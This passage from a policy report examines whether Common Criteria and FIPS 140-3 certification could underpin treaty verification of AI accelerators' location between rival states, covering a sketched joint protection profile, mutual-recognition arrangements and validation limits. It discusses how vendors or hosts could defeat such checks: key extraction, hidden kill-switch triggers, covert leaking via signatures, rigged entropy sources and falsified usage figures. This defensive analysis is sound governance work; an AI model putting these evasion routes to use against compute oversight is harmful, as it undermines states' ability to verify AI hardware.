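The *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages* (Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales, 2025) has the opposite strengths. It covers the chips in payment cards, electronic passports and similar products, and Germany's certification body has certified it. It assumes that attackers have High attack potential and that nobody can control the chip or its surroundings once it is in use. These are the right assumptions to make about a host state. The profile also requires evaluators to verify that nobody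 can abuse the factory's test software after delivery. An optional package covers loading new software while the chip is in service.

It would still be awkward for an accelerator, because the profile covers the chip but generally not the application software that runs on it. The firmware that answers the challenge would need a further evaluation. CCDB's *Dedicated Security Components (DSC) Essential Security Requirements* (2016), from a working group of the board that maintains Common Criteria, noted that an earlier version of the profile was aimed at makers of separate chips and not at device makers. That was one reason to start work on the DSC profile.

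A separate security chip would be a serious weakness in a location check. The host could unsolder it from the accelerator board, leave it beside the server in Singapore and ship the accelerator elsewhere. The root of trust therefore has to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor whose location matters. Evaluators have dealt with such designs. The 2024 list of Common Criteria products includes the Secure Processor Unit inside Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, a smartphone chip, at EAL5+ with AVA_VAN.5. The certificate covers only the security unit, not the rest of the phone chip.

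Perhaps the best precedent for a governance feature is the tachograph, which records how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel and is the subject of an ENISA annex. The haulier has the device in its own lorry and may profit from falsifying its records, much as a host state might. Newer European tachographs also record the lorry's position from satellite signals, which a chip in a server rack cannot receive.

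No collaborative profile covers a data-centre accelerator or a location check based on signal delay. Common Criteria's official list, *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*, covers products such as firewalls, disk encryption, databases, printers and fingerprint readers. As of July 2026, none of the three versions of the DSC profile had its own certificate, so the profile was outside the arrangement under which governments recognise each other's certificates.

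### A profile for the timed challenge

Two states could write the missing profile together, which would meet the acceptance test that both sides agree on the requirements. The sketch below draws the boundary around the root of trust, the firmware that answers challenges, and every connection between them and the rest of the accelerator.

**Assets.** The verifying side wants to protect the private key and the firmware, because its location evidence depends on them. The host wants to protect its models and data, and its ability to keep using the chip.

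**Threats from the host.** The host might extract the key by probing the chip, measuring its power use or disturbing it with a laser. It might also load fake firmware or reinstall an old version with a known bug.

The vendor and the verifying side could both pose threats. The vendor might keep a copy of each key and forge replies that make the host appear to be cheating. Either might hide a shutdown command in a random number, secretly send out the host's data in the signatures, or use an update to add a function.

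The profile assumes that the verifying side runs the server and knows exactly where it is. It also assumes that the register matching public keys to chips is correct, which both sides would need to check at the factory, and that the signature algorithm is sound, since Common Criteria vulnerability analysis does not cover it. The profile deliberately omits the usual assumptions of a locked room and an honest administrator.

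**Functional requirements.**

1. The chip generates its own private key and never releases it, so the vendor has no copy to keep.
2. The chip signs each number that it receives, using a method that allows only one valid signature per message. Many common methods allow several, and a dishonest chip could choose among them to pass out secret data a few bits at a time.
3. The root of trust is on the same piece of silicon as the processor and resists probing, power measurement and induced faults. If it detects tampering, it stops signing and does nothing else. A chip that shut down completely would contain a kill switch.
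4. The root of trust runs only firmware that both states have signed, refuses older versions, and includes the version number in every signed reply.
5. The root of trust has no connection through which it could read the host's models and data, or slow or stop the processor.
6. The host can read a log of every challenge and firmware change.

None of the six requirements mentions location. The evaluators would certify only that the chip protects its key and signs fresh numbers, and the server's operator would calculate the distance.

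EAL5 is a reasonable base for the assurance package, with four additions. AVA_VAN.5 would require the most thorough search for weaknesses, in which unlimited access to the device adds no points to an attack's difficulty score. ADV_IMP.2 would require the vendor to match all of the security code and circuits to the design, while EAL5 requires this only for a sample. ALC_DVS.2 would require stronger evidence of security at the vendor's development sites, and ALC_FLR.3 would require a systematic process for handling flaws and sending out fixes.

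This is demanding but plausible. In 2024 the French scheme certified an NXP microcontroller for cars at EAL5+ with the first three of these additions and a simpler version of the fourth. Extending the package to the whole accelerator would cost far more, and might not be feasible for a product that its vendor replaces every year or two.

### The vendor as a suspect

Individual protection profiles usually assume a friendly owner, but the Common Criteria method does not require them to. Smart-card evaluators have always had to consider attacks by the cardholder, so the existing rules are fairly well suited to a verifying side that distrusts the host.

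Common Criteria evaluation is poorly suited to a host that fears the vendor. The vendor chooses the boundary of what is evaluated, writes the design documents, supplies the samples and answers the evaluators' questions. Evaluators inspect its development sites, but mainly to check that outsiders cannot steal the design or alter the product. The Common Criteria methodology does list one attack in which someone substitutes a different product during delivery, but the remedy is a secure delivery procedure that the vendor itself operates. A vendor could follow that procedure perfectly and still ship altered chips to one customer.

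A joint profile could name the vendor as a threat, and requirements 1, 2 and 5 in the sketch do so in effect. The evaluators would then need evidence that did not come from the vendor alone, such as chips they picked from a shipment themselves.

### Showing that nothing else is there

The requirement "the chip has no undeclared functions" would be unworkable, because an evaluator could fail a chip by finding such a function but could never confirm that a chip has none.

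Requirement 5 partly avoids this problem by forbidding the connections that the most worrying hidden functions would need, rather than forbidding every hidden function. A trigger inside the root of trust could not shut down the processor if no circuit connected the two. Evaluators can trace a limited number of connections in the design and check each one. They would miss a trigger elsewhere in the accelerator, because almost all of the chip lies outside the boundary.

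The Common Criteria methodology has some advice on finding back-doors, mostly suited to software. Evaluators may find one by chance during other tests. They can also run the product in a debugging mode, exercise every documented interface, and read the code of any modules that never ran. This would catch a secret remote-access program that no documented command uses.

Module-level testing could easily miss the trigger from the previous section, a single 128-bit number that disables the chip. The comparison with that number could be one line in the module that handles challenges, which runs in every test. To find it, evaluators would have to track individual lines and ask why one branch never ran. The full code that ADV_IMP.2 provides would make this possible for the root of trust. Evaluators could do something similar for the hardware design in a circuit simulator, but that would not cover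 the finished silicon. Close reading does not guarantee success either, since evaluators have missed even accidental flaws in certified chips.

A host could reasonably ask that the profile require evaluators to do this line-by-line work. It would still not prove that the trigger was absent, but the host would know what the evaluators had looked at and could have its own engineers repeat the work.

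### Keeping up with patches

A Common Criteria certificate describes the product on one date. Swedish evaluators must search the public vulnerability databases again if 30 days or more pass between their last search and their final report. But the certificate can then stay on the official list for up to five years, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025), or longer if the vendor gets an extension.

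In the meantime, the vendor will want to issue patches. The usual answer is a procedure called *assurance continuity*:

1. The vendor lists every change since the certified version and explains how each affects security, in an impact analysis report.
2. The certification body decides whether the changes are minor or major.
3. If they are minor, the body publishes a maintenance report that extends the certificate to the new version, usually without a new laboratory evaluation.
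4. If they are major, a laboratory evaluates the new version and reuses whatever earlier results the changes did not affect.

Maintenance covers changes to the product, not advances in attack methods. For those, a laboratory can repeat the vulnerability analysis on the unchanged product.

The minor route works well when everyone trusts the vendor and the certification body. It saves a vendor from paying for a new evaluation after correcting a spelling mistake in a menu. A rival, however, would have to rely on the vendor's description of its own changes and a foreign official's desk review agreeing that they are minor. Inserting the trigger takes one line of code, so two rivals would probably have to treat every change to the root of trust's firmware as major. Re-evaluation could then leave a publicly known bug unpatched for months.

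Some vendors have begun to certify the patching process as well. The certificate for the German firewall genuscreen 8.0 includes a patch-management component, so evaluators examined how the vendor prepares and issues its fixes. This is quicker, but it relies on the vendor to follow the process unsupervised, and the host doubts that it will.

The dual signatures in requirement 4 offer a better compromise. The root of trust's firmware is small, so engineers from both states could compare the old and new source code, build the new version independently and check that they get the same file. If both states sign, the patch goes out within days and the laboratory evaluates it afterwards. The host might refuse to sign or install a fix for a bug it is exploiting. But every signed reply includes the version number, so the verifying side would know which chips were still running the old firmware and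 could stop relying on their replies after an agreed deadline.

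## How far do states accept each other's Common Criteria certificates?

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) provides for mutual recognition of Common Criteria certificates. Twenty-six governments signed its current text in September 2014. Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA* listed 36 participants on 24 September 2026. Eighteen of them, including the United States, Germany, Japan and India, issue certificates and accept each other's. The other eighteen, including the United Kingdom, Israel, Pakistan and Ukraine, only accept certificates. Neither China nor Russia is on the list.

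Many of the participating bodies belong to defence ministries or intelligence services. The American scheme has its office at Fort Meade, the home of the National Security Agency. Spain's certification body is part of the National Intelligence Centre, and Greece's participant is its National Intelligence Service. Allies may find this reassuring, since these agencies know how attackers work, but a rival would be getting its certificates from agencies it suspects of planting backdoors.

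### What recognition commits a state to

In the arrangement's glossary, recognising a certificate means acknowledging that the other state's evaluators and certifiers appear to have worked professionally and under the agreed conditions, and intending to give the certificate the same weight as one's own. Recognition does not commit a state to buying the product or believing that it is secure.

A recognised certificate can carry little weight if the buyer has requirements of its own. American national security agencies choose from a list of products that meet the profiles the American scheme has approved. atsec's *One Year of EUCC* reports that the laboratory completed more than 238 evaluations under the German, Swedish and Italian schemes, and that 52 of the products are on the American list. Germany accounted for about half of the evaluations but only four of the listed products. Some vendors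 never sought American customers, so these figures don't give a rejection rate. But a product can have a certificate that the United States recognises and still be missing from the list.

Three articles of the 2014 text weaken the commitment further:

- *Article 3* covers exceptions. A participant may decline a certificate if recognising it would break national, international or European law. It may also decline one for any use that involves classified information.
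- *Article 11* covers disputes. Participants first negotiate and then take the matter to the Management Committee, on which they all sit. If that fails, a participant may stop recognising the certificates in question.
- *Article 18* covers legal force. The participants agree that the arrangement does not bind them in national or international law, and that they will not try to enforce it in any court.

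If two rivals relied on these rules for the accelerator with the timed location check, the verifying side might come to suspect that the laboratory had missed a way to copy the private key. It could complain, negotiate and finally refuse the certificate without breaking any rule. Allies can tolerate this because a refusal leads to a lost sale or a second evaluation. Under a treaty, a refusal would leave thousands of chips without accepted evidence of where they are. A state could even start a dispute as an excuse to leave the treaty. The treaty would therefore have to specify what happens to the chips while a certificate is in dispute.

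The Common Criteria news archive, which goes back to 2009, records no refusal of this kind, although participants would have good reason to keep one quiet.

### The EAL2 ceiling

Under Article 2, participants recognise a certificate for a product evaluated against a collaborative Protection Profile (cPP) as long as the profile's assurance requirements go no higher than EAL4. They recognise other product certificates only up to EAL2. In both cases they also recognise the component for handling reported flaws.

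A vendor can still pay for a deeper evaluation, but participants abroad recognise the result only up to the limit, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. If BSI certifies a security chip at EAL5+ without a cPP, the other participants have agreed to treat it as an EAL2 chip.

EAL2 gives little assurance of tamper resistance. It requires only AVA_VAN.2, which a chip can pass despite a successful attack if that attack scores at least 10 points for difficulty. Suppose one expert can steal the accelerator's key in two weeks, using ordinary tools and a manual that the vendor shares under a confidentiality agreement. If the host owns the chip, the attack scores 2 for time, 6 for expertise, 3 for knowledge and nothing for opportunity or equipment. That adds up to 11, so the chip passes.

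The cPP route is only slightly better. EAL4 includes AVA_VAN.3, which raises that threshold to 14 points. If the same expert needed two months, the attack would score 16 and the chip would pass again. The joint profile in the previous section calls for AVA_VAN.5, which the CCRA does not recognise by either route. A relying state may read the full certificate and accept the higher result, but the CCRA does not oblige it to.

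Participants in the arrangement also recognise certificates for Protection Profiles, which confirm that a profile's requirements are complete and consistent. Two rivals could ask a participant's certification body to check their joint profile, whatever they decided about the chips.

Under Common Criteria Portal's *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000), participants recognised certificates up to EAL4 whether or not the product followed a shared profile. The 2014 reform lowered this general limit. The Management Committee said it wanted comparable and reproducible results at a reasonable cost, and that vendors should not have to certify a product several times against slightly different national requirements. With a collaborative Protection Profile (cPP), every laboratory works from the same requirements and tests.

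The reform was slow even among governments that wanted it. The committee published its aims in September 2012 and agreed on a text a year later. Each country's lawyers then reviewed the text, and the governments signed in September 2014. The transition lasted until September 2017.

### How a state earns the right to issue certificates

Under Article 9, a new participant needs the unanimous consent of the existing ones. A state that only wants to accept certificates does not have to run a scheme of its own. Issuing them is much harder, because the others have to trust the new state's certification body. They build this trust through *shadow certification*:

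1. The state sets up a certification body and approves laboratories to work with it.
2. The body certifies real products while experts from other issuing states watch.
3. The experts report on whether the body is competent and follows the rules.
4. The participants decide whether to accept it as an issuer.

Certification bodies from India and Malaysia audited Qatar's scheme and reported to the arrangement's committee, according to Gulf Times' *Qatar obtains cybersecurity certification from CCRA*. The arrangement accepted Qatar as an issuer in March 2023, almost seven years after announcing that Qatar had joined. Poland took a little over four years. Singapore took two and a half, but it had been a member before.

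Issuing bodies then agree to be reassessed periodically by experts from other participants. These reassessments are formally voluntary, but refusing one would give others a reason to doubt a body's certificates.

Shadow certification is a good way to detect carelessness in an organisation but a poor way to detect dishonesty. A body could follow every rule while the experts were watching and later approve an altered chip because its government asked it to. The second acceptance test is that the relying state trusts the evaluators or has its own among them. To meet it, the relying state's experts would have to take part in evaluating the chip itself, not just in an earlier check of the body that certified it.

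Still, negotiators could build on shadow certification. Under agreed rules, officials from one state already sit with another state's certifiers, read their files and question their decisions. Two rivals could apply the same practice to every certificate for an AI chip.

### India, Pakistan and other uneasy partners

The arrangement includes states that are hostile to each other. The Management Committee accepted India as an issuer of certificates on 30 August 2013. Pakistan's Ministry of Defence takes part as a consuming participant, which only accepts certificates. Both countries signed the 2014 text, which the committee announced from New Delhi. The announcements do not show when Pakistan first joined, so it is unclear whether it had a say in India's acceptance.

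The Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme's *International Partners* describes consuming participants as countries that agree to recognise the issuers' certificates. Within the arrangement's limits, Pakistan's defence ministry has therefore agreed to give a certificate from an Indian government office the same weight as one from Germany. Both countries stayed in the arrangement through their armed conflict in May 2025 and were still listed as participants in September 2026.

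It is hard to tell whether Pakistan's recognition of Indian certificates has ever mattered in practice. The CCRA's announcements do not mention any Pakistani agency relying on an Indian certificate or refusing one. The question may rarely come up, because Pakistan suspended trade with India in 2019 and a Pakistani ministry that wants a certified firewall can choose one with a German or American certificate. If an Indian-certified product did reach a sensitive Pakistani network, Pakistan could decline the certificate for classified uses under Article 3.

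Pakistan is building its own capacity. Pakistan National Accreditation Council's *Accreditation Document* shows that the council first accredited a Common Criteria laboratory in Islamabad on 7 October 2025. Later that month, Profit's *Pakistan makes adoption of national cybersecurity standards mandatory for all sectors* (2025) reported that vendors will have to meet Pakistan's own security standards, which follow Common Criteria and the American FIPS 140, by June 2028. After that, selling a product that claims security functions without meeting the standards will be illegal. None of this shows that Pakistan distrusts Indian certificates in particular, since many states with friendlier neighbours also want their own laboratories. If Pakistan ever applies to issue certificates, Indian experts could in principle be among its assessors, as they were for Qatar.

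Other pairs of participants are nearly as awkward. Israel signed the 2014 text alongside Malaysia and Pakistan, neither of which had diplomatic relations with Israel. Cyprus joined in August 2025, although Turkey, an issuing participant, does not recognise the Cypriot government. If the participants followed Article 9, Turkey must have consented to its entry.

These cases are evidence that states can share technical rules with governments they distrust, at least when membership requires little of them and they can ignore any certificate that worries them. They are weak evidence about AI chips, because no participant has had to rely on a rival's certificate to keep its own data centres running or to tell whether the rival is secretly training a large model.

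### China outside the arrangement

The unanimity rule makes it difficult for China or Russia to join, because a single objection can keep a state out. The United States, Japan and India would vote on a Chinese application, and Ukraine, which joined in June 2025, would vote on a Russian one.

In September 2010 the Management Committee acknowledged that countries outside the arrangement had set up Common Criteria schemes. It said members were sharing information about these schemes and each government could respond as it saw fit, including through talks. It also said the arrangement was open to new applications. The committee named no country, but China, which had adopted the same criteria as a national standard, is among those that fit the description.

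It is unclear whether China has ever shown interest in joining. The news archive has no record of a Chinese application, but the committee uses it to announce new members, so an informal approach that failed would probably not appear there.

China might not gain much from membership. As a consuming participant, it would agree to recognise American certificates, while the United States would have no duty to recognise Chinese ones. To become an issuer, China would have to let foreign experts watch its certifiers at work. Chinese experts might then one day assess the American scheme at Fort Meade, which American officials would find at least as uncomfortable as China would find foreign scrutiny of its own scheme.

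A Chinese company can get a Common Criteria certificate even if China is not a member of the recognition arrangement, and recognition depends on who issued the certificate, not on who made the product. atsec's *Common Criteria* page lists a 2026 certificate at EAL3+ for the MA5800, a network device made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that the United States has restricted on security grounds. A private certification body in Europe issued it under the EU's new scheme.

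The same route could work for an AI chip, with a body in a third country evaluating a Chinese or American design. A serious evaluation would require the vendor to show that body much of its design documentation. The standard EAL3 package, unlike EAL4, does not include source code, so Huawei's certificate is not evidence that a Chinese vendor would show foreign evaluators the internal design of an AI chip.

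Kallberg (2012), in *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik*, listed several obstacles to Common Criteria becoming a global standard, including its rigid framework, the speed of technical change and the growing militarisation of cyberspace. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement has since grown from 26 participants in 2014 to 36. All ten newcomers joined as consuming participants, and none is a major maker of advanced chips. Their joining has expanded the market for existing certificates, but it has not tested whether the leading technological rivals could accept each other's.

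### Europe's deeper recognition

European governments went further than the CCRA, particularly for tamper-resistant hardware. Their agreement is named after SOG-IS, a group of senior officials responsible for information security. According to BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*, eleven countries signed the first version in 1998, when Europe still had its own evaluation criteria. A second version extended the agreement to Common Criteria in 1999.

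Under the third version, SOG-IS (2010), the signatories recognise certificates for ordinary products up to EAL4. They recognise certificates up to EAL7 in the "technical domains" for smart cards and similar devices and for hardware in tamper-resistant boxes, provided that a body approved for that domain issued the certificate.

The same certificate can therefore be worth different amounts to different buyers. sec-certs, a database of security certificates, includes one that the Swedish certification body issued in September 2022 for a data diode from Owl, an American company. The diode reached EAL4 with AVA_VAN.4, and the certificate lists both the CCRA and SOG-IS under its recognition. If the diode counts as an ordinary product, the results are as follows:

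| Buyer | What its government recognises | Attacks the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish agency | The full result, with AVA_VAN.4 | Those scoring under 20 points |
| French agency, under SOG-IS | EAL4, with AVA_VAN.3 | Those scoring under 14 points |
| Japanese agency, under the CCRA | EAL2, with AVA_VAN.2 | Those scoring under 10 points |

The diode is equally secure in all three countries. The difference is in how much each government has agreed to believe.

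SOG-IS could recognise smart card certificates at higher assurance levels because its members had worked together more. Specialists from the certification bodies, laboratories and chip makers meet regularly to discuss new attacks, keep a common list of them and agree on how many points to give each one. So when a German laboratory reports that a chip resists laser attacks, a French certifier knows roughly which attacks it tried.

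For two rivals, this is the most relevant example of recognition, because a root of trust resembles a smart card more than a firewall. It is also the hardest to copy, because a shared list of the best attacks on security chips would help each state's laboratories test the other's chips but would also help its spies steal keys from them. Rivals could perhaps share only attacks that are already public, but each would then know that the other's laboratories might be withholding better ones.

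When the EU passed its Cybersecurity Act in 2019, only some member states had signed SOG-IS, and companies could still need separate certificates in several countries. In the Act's recitals (reproduced in *TITLE III*, a guide by the law firm Hannes Snellman), legislators called efforts at mutual recognition within the Union "only partly successful". Recognition was incomplete even though member states already shared courts, a single market and, in most cases, a military alliance.

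The EU replaced a voluntary agreement with law. According to the European Commission, the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC) builds on the SOG-IS agreement. ENISA notes that certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025, at two levels, "substantial" and "high", depending on how deeply evaluators search for vulnerabilities. A certificate from one member state is valid in all of them. European courts can enforce the rules, whereas Article 18 of the CCRA rules out enforcement in court. Rival states could not easily copy the EU scheme, because neither would accept the authority of a shared court.

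### Keeping the two systems together

The new European scheme nearly ended some of the recognition established by the older agreements. Under the Cybersecurity Act, national schemes lose their effect once a European scheme covers the same products. According to atsec, national schemes in the EU have not been allowed to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026. Seven of the CCRA's eighteen issuing participants are EU members, including Germany, France and the Netherlands. If these seven issued certificates only under a scheme outside the CCRA, vendors certified there could lose recognition in countries such as Japan and the United States.

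Before the change, Eurosmart (2023), a smart-card industry association, called international recognition mandatory for business and asked that member states be allowed to keep their existing agreements, mainly the CCRA, until the EUCC had an equivalent. It also warned that a "big bang" switch could damage vendors' trust in Common Criteria.

The EUCC and the CCRA have had terms for coexistence since 2025. Under these terms, atsec's private certification body, which issues EUCC certificates, expects to keep working with the Swedish government's scheme as a licensed body. Sweden's scheme remains on the CCRA's list of issuers, so the government appears to keep its place in the arrangement while a company does the certifying. The two systems also share a technical basis, since the regulation in EUR-Lex (2025) defines Common Criteria as either the 2022 ISO standards or the edition that the CCRA's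 participants publish.

The change still caused friction, even among close allies that agreed on the criteria and already knew one another's laboratories. In May 2026 Eurosmart (2026) told the EU that earlier moves from national to European schemes had shown that poor safeguards may create needless costs and delays for manufacturers without improving security. Eurosmart has an interest in making this complaint because it represents the companies that pay those costs.

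The switch to private certification bodies has mixed effects for an AI chip agreement. A rival may be less suspicious of a company than of an intelligence agency, and could choose a company in a neutral country. But a company depends on its home government for accreditation, and that government can pressure it or order it to keep quiet.

### States that stopped issuing

Some countries have stopped issuing certificates without any dispute with other states. The United Kingdom, one of the founders of Common Criteria, stopped in October 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that good security also depends on how vendors develop products, how organisations design their systems and how quickly they respond to threats. It considered evaluating individual products less and less relevant, saw limited demand from British buyers and developers, and concluded that a national scheme was no longer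 a good use of its resources. The UK still recognises other countries' certificates and helps to write collaborative profiles.

Singapore left the arrangement in June 2015 because it could not give the programme the resources it thought necessary. It returned a year later as a consuming participant and began issuing certificates in 2019. New Zealand, which had run a joint scheme with Australia, became a consuming participant in October 2021 because it was doing little of the work.

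These withdrawals harmed few people, since vendors could take their products to another country's scheme. A joint scheme between two rivals would have no such alternative. If one side closed its certification body, the other would lose its partner for evaluations and firmware reviews, and chips already in use would soon be running versions that only one state had examined. The state that withdrew could give the same reasons as Britain and Singapore, and its rival could not tell whether they were true.

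## What does FIPS 140-3 validation prove, and who accepts it?

The Cryptographic Module Validation Program, run jointly by the United States and Canada, is narrower than Common Criteria. Its standard, FIPS 140-3, is a US Federal Information Processing Standard that applies only to a *cryptographic module*, meaning the hardware, software or firmware inside a defined boundary that performs cryptography and holds keys. An accelerator's root of trust fits that description. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security announced the program in July 1995.

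Before 1995, each government office had to judge encryption products for itself, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025). US agencies must now use validated modules wherever they protect sensitive but unclassified information with cryptography. Under the manual, data encrypted with an unvalidated module counts as unencrypted. Canada only recommends validated modules to its departments.

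### Testing against a list

The vendor hires an accredited laboratory, which follows ISO/IEC 24759. This international standard splits each requirement into an assertion, the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must take. One assertion might be that the root of trust can erase its private key. The vendor would document where the key is stored and which command erases it. The tester would run the command and check that the chip could no longer sign.

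The programme reviews the laboratory's report and issues one certificate for both governments, so neither has to recognise a certificate from the other. Few certification schemes are shared by two states, but these two are close intelligence allies.

The manual describes this work as conformance testing. A Common Criteria laboratory at the higher levels invents attacks and scores their difficulty, whereas a FIPS laboratory checks a module against a fixed list and passes or fails it. NIST (2011) still reported that testing found security flaws in 61 per cent of the modules that vendors submitted, which the vendors then corrected. The figure comes from the programme itself and dates from the previous standard, FIPS 140-2.

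### The four levels

The standard has eleven areas of requirements, from interfaces and user roles to physical security and the way the vendor develops the module. Each area has four levels. The physical requirements differ most from level to level:

| Level | Physical protection | Value against a host that owns the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts; a software library can qualify | None |
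| 2 | A coating, enclosure or seal that shows visible damage after tampering | None, unless an inspector looks at the chip |
| 3 | A hard coating or strong enclosure that an intruder would probably wreck the module by forcing; erasure of keys if someone opens a cover | Makes the circuits harder to reach |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any side, with immediate erasure of keys; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature and against induced faults | Suits a module in an unguarded place |

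The certificate's overall level is the lowest level the module reached in any area. Apple, for example, is seeking validation of the hardware key store in its own processors at Level 2 overall but Level 3 for physical security. Two states that wanted a tamper-resistant root of trust would therefore have to specify the level for each area.

They would also need an estimate of how long an attack takes, which the levels do not supply. The verifying side cannot tell from a Level 3 certificate whether a skilled team needs a week or a year to extract the key. The certificate also does not rule out the power-measurement attack from the Common Criteria example. One of the eleven areas, non-invasive security, covers such attacks, but vendors have commonly stated in public documents that FIPS 140-3 does not yet require it, because NIST has not approved tests for it. A vendor may choose to claim some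 protection under another heading. The attack that scored 22 points under Common Criteria might therefore not affect a FIPS validation, even at Level 4.

### Algorithms, randomness and self-tests

FIPS 140-3 validation gives assurance only about a module's approved algorithms, though the module may contain others. A separate NIST programme tests each approved algorithm by giving it inputs and comparing the results with known correct answers, and the module's certificate lists the algorithm certificates.

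The list of approved algorithms is mostly a strength because it excludes weak home-made ciphers. But the US government controls the list, and NIST once approved a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that many cryptographers believe the National Security Agency had weakened. A rival state would therefore want a say in what the list includes.

The list does at least include RSA, an older signature method that NIST still approves and that suits the timed location check. RSA can be set up to allow only one valid signature per message, which the joint profile sketched earlier requires to stop a dishonest chip from leaking data. However, a large quantum computer could forge RSA signatures, and NIST's main replacement, ML-DSA, allows many valid signatures for the same message. A treaty meant to last for decades would have to choose between quantum resistance and unique signatures, or find another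 way to block the leak.

Keys also need randomness. Suppose a fault in the root of trust leaves only 40 unpredictable bits in a 256-bit key. An attacker who tests a billion keys per second could try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possibilities in 18 minutes, without touching the chip. The key would still look random to anyone who inspected it.

To prevent this, the programme requires a separate validation of the *entropy source*, the part of the module that collects unpredictable physical noise. The laboratory studies the design and runs statistical tests on at least a million raw samples. This catches accidental flaws well, but a vendor that wanted to predict the module's keys could replace the noise with the output of a cipher whose secret key it knew. The samples would still pass every statistical test, and only someone who compared the finished circuit with the design would notice.

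*Self-tests* check the module in use. The module verifies its firmware when it starts and checks each algorithm with a fixed calculation before first use. If a result is wrong, the module stops. A self-test can detect a damaged circuit, but it would not find the 128-bit trigger that disables a chip, because it uses the same inputs every time. Self-tests can also introduce flaws. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), an unsigned blog article, describes a self-test flaw that left a validated YubiKey, a login token, weaker than the consumer model.

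### What validation would cover in an accelerator

The vendor could draw the module boundary around the root of trust alone. Samsung and Kioxia, which make storage chips, have each submitted a "sub-chip", a cryptographic module that forms part of a larger chip. The programme has a process for moving a validated sub-chip to a new chip, which would suit a vendor that replaces its accelerators every year or two.

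The certificate would then cover how the root of trust generates and stores its key, signs numbers, checks new firmware and responds to tampering. A location check depends on these functions, and a relying state would learn a good deal from a competent test of them.

As under the joint profile, the certificate would cover only part of the location check. The laboratory has no requirement for a time limit on the signature, and someone else has to vouch for the server, its clock and the register of keys.

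Usage reporting would benefit even less. Suppose firmware outside the module's boundary counts the hours an accelerator has spent on training. If the host alters that firmware to report 100 hours instead of 4,000, the root of trust will still produce a valid signature on the false figure, and the validated module will have done everything its certificate covers.

Validation would give the host little assurance against hidden functions. The laboratory examines only the part of the accelerator inside the cryptographic boundary, and it uses the code and circuit descriptions to confirm the stated design, not to search for triggers.

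A certificate's caveats can also limit what validation proves. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a set of web pages that the agency still updates, includes the certificate of the Go Cryptographic Module, a Level 1 software library. The certificate carries a caveat that the programme gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside. The same caveat would be serious for an accelerator whose vendor loads private keys at its factory, because the validation would not show that those keys are strong. This is another reason for the joint profile's rule that each chip generates its own.

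The Go certificate also applies only when the module runs in its approved mode. Owners often have reasons to turn such a mode off. The blog article repeats a sales engineer's claim that over 90 per cent of one vendor's customers turn it off on the validated key-storage devices they buy. Even if that is exaggerated, the verifying side would want each signed reply to show which mode the chip was in.

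Tamper response can make an honest host look suspect. If a power fault or overheating makes a Level 4 module erase its key, the host can still compute with the accelerator but can no longer prove the chip's location. The host's rival will stop receiving that proof, as it might if the key had been stolen or the chip smuggled. The two states would need a procedure for inspecting such a chip and registering a new key.

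### Queues, patches and expiry

A vendor can wait a long time for a FIPS 140-3 certificate. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, released a version with post-quantum algorithms in April 2025 and received validation for it about 19 months later, in November 2026 (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). Hurst counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026, and only 14 covered ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature algorithm.

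NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 modules on 30 November 2026, down from about 200 in early September. A solid-state drive by the Korean company SK hynix had been waiting for reviewers since August 2025. One Intel module spent 341 days on the list, including 250 waiting for review to begin (sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*). These times exclude the laboratory's earlier work. The validation programme has about 15 staff, according to *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025). A draft report by NIST (2025) called the process "heavily manual" and set out plans to automate it.

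To shorten the queue, the programme offers *interim validation*. Programme staff check that an eligible submission is complete but do not review it in full, and the certificate lasts two years instead of the usual five. American buyers may reasonably accept this because they trust the laboratories, but a rival would be relying on a laboratory's report that had received hardly any official scrutiny. A joint scheme should therefore either exclude interim validation or have evaluators from both states in the laboratory.

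As with Common Criteria, the certificate still covers only the old version after a firmware change. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, revised August 2026) nevertheless strongly recommends installing security patches at once and then submitting the new version for expedited review.

That advice makes sense when the owner is the one at risk. Rivals would still need the joint profile's rule that both states sign each patch before a chip runs it.

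Whole standards expire too. The last FIPS 140-2 certificates reached the end of their term on 21 September 2026. The programme then moved them to a "Historical" list, and agencies may use those modules only in existing systems. If a treaty had required only "a current FIPS certificate", thousands of chips could have fallen out of compliance that week because of a decision by one party's standards agency, even though the hardware had not changed.

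The programme began accepting FIPS 140-3 submissions in September 2020 but did not issue the first certificates, all for Apple software, until December 2022, according to atsec's *The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) issues the first FIPS 140-3 certificates* (2022).

### One international text, several national schemes

FIPS 140-3 takes most of its technical requirements from ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard for cryptographic modules, and its tests from ISO/IEC 24759. The first edition of ISO/IEC 19790 drew on FIPS 140-2, the previous US standard. According to the Federal Register (2019) notice, the United States adopted the international standard because companies now build, sell and use commercial cryptography all over the world.

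A rival could find this attractive because the requirements belong to an international body in which China takes part, so a state can adopt them without appearing to follow Washington.

FIPS 140-3 cites specific editions of two international standards, ISO/IEC 19790:2012 and ISO/IEC 24759:2017. ISO/IEC published new editions of both in 2025, but these do not change the American tests until NIST adopts them. A scheme that moved to the new editions before then would be testing against different documents from the American scheme. Rival states would have to name the editions in their agreement and decide who may update them.

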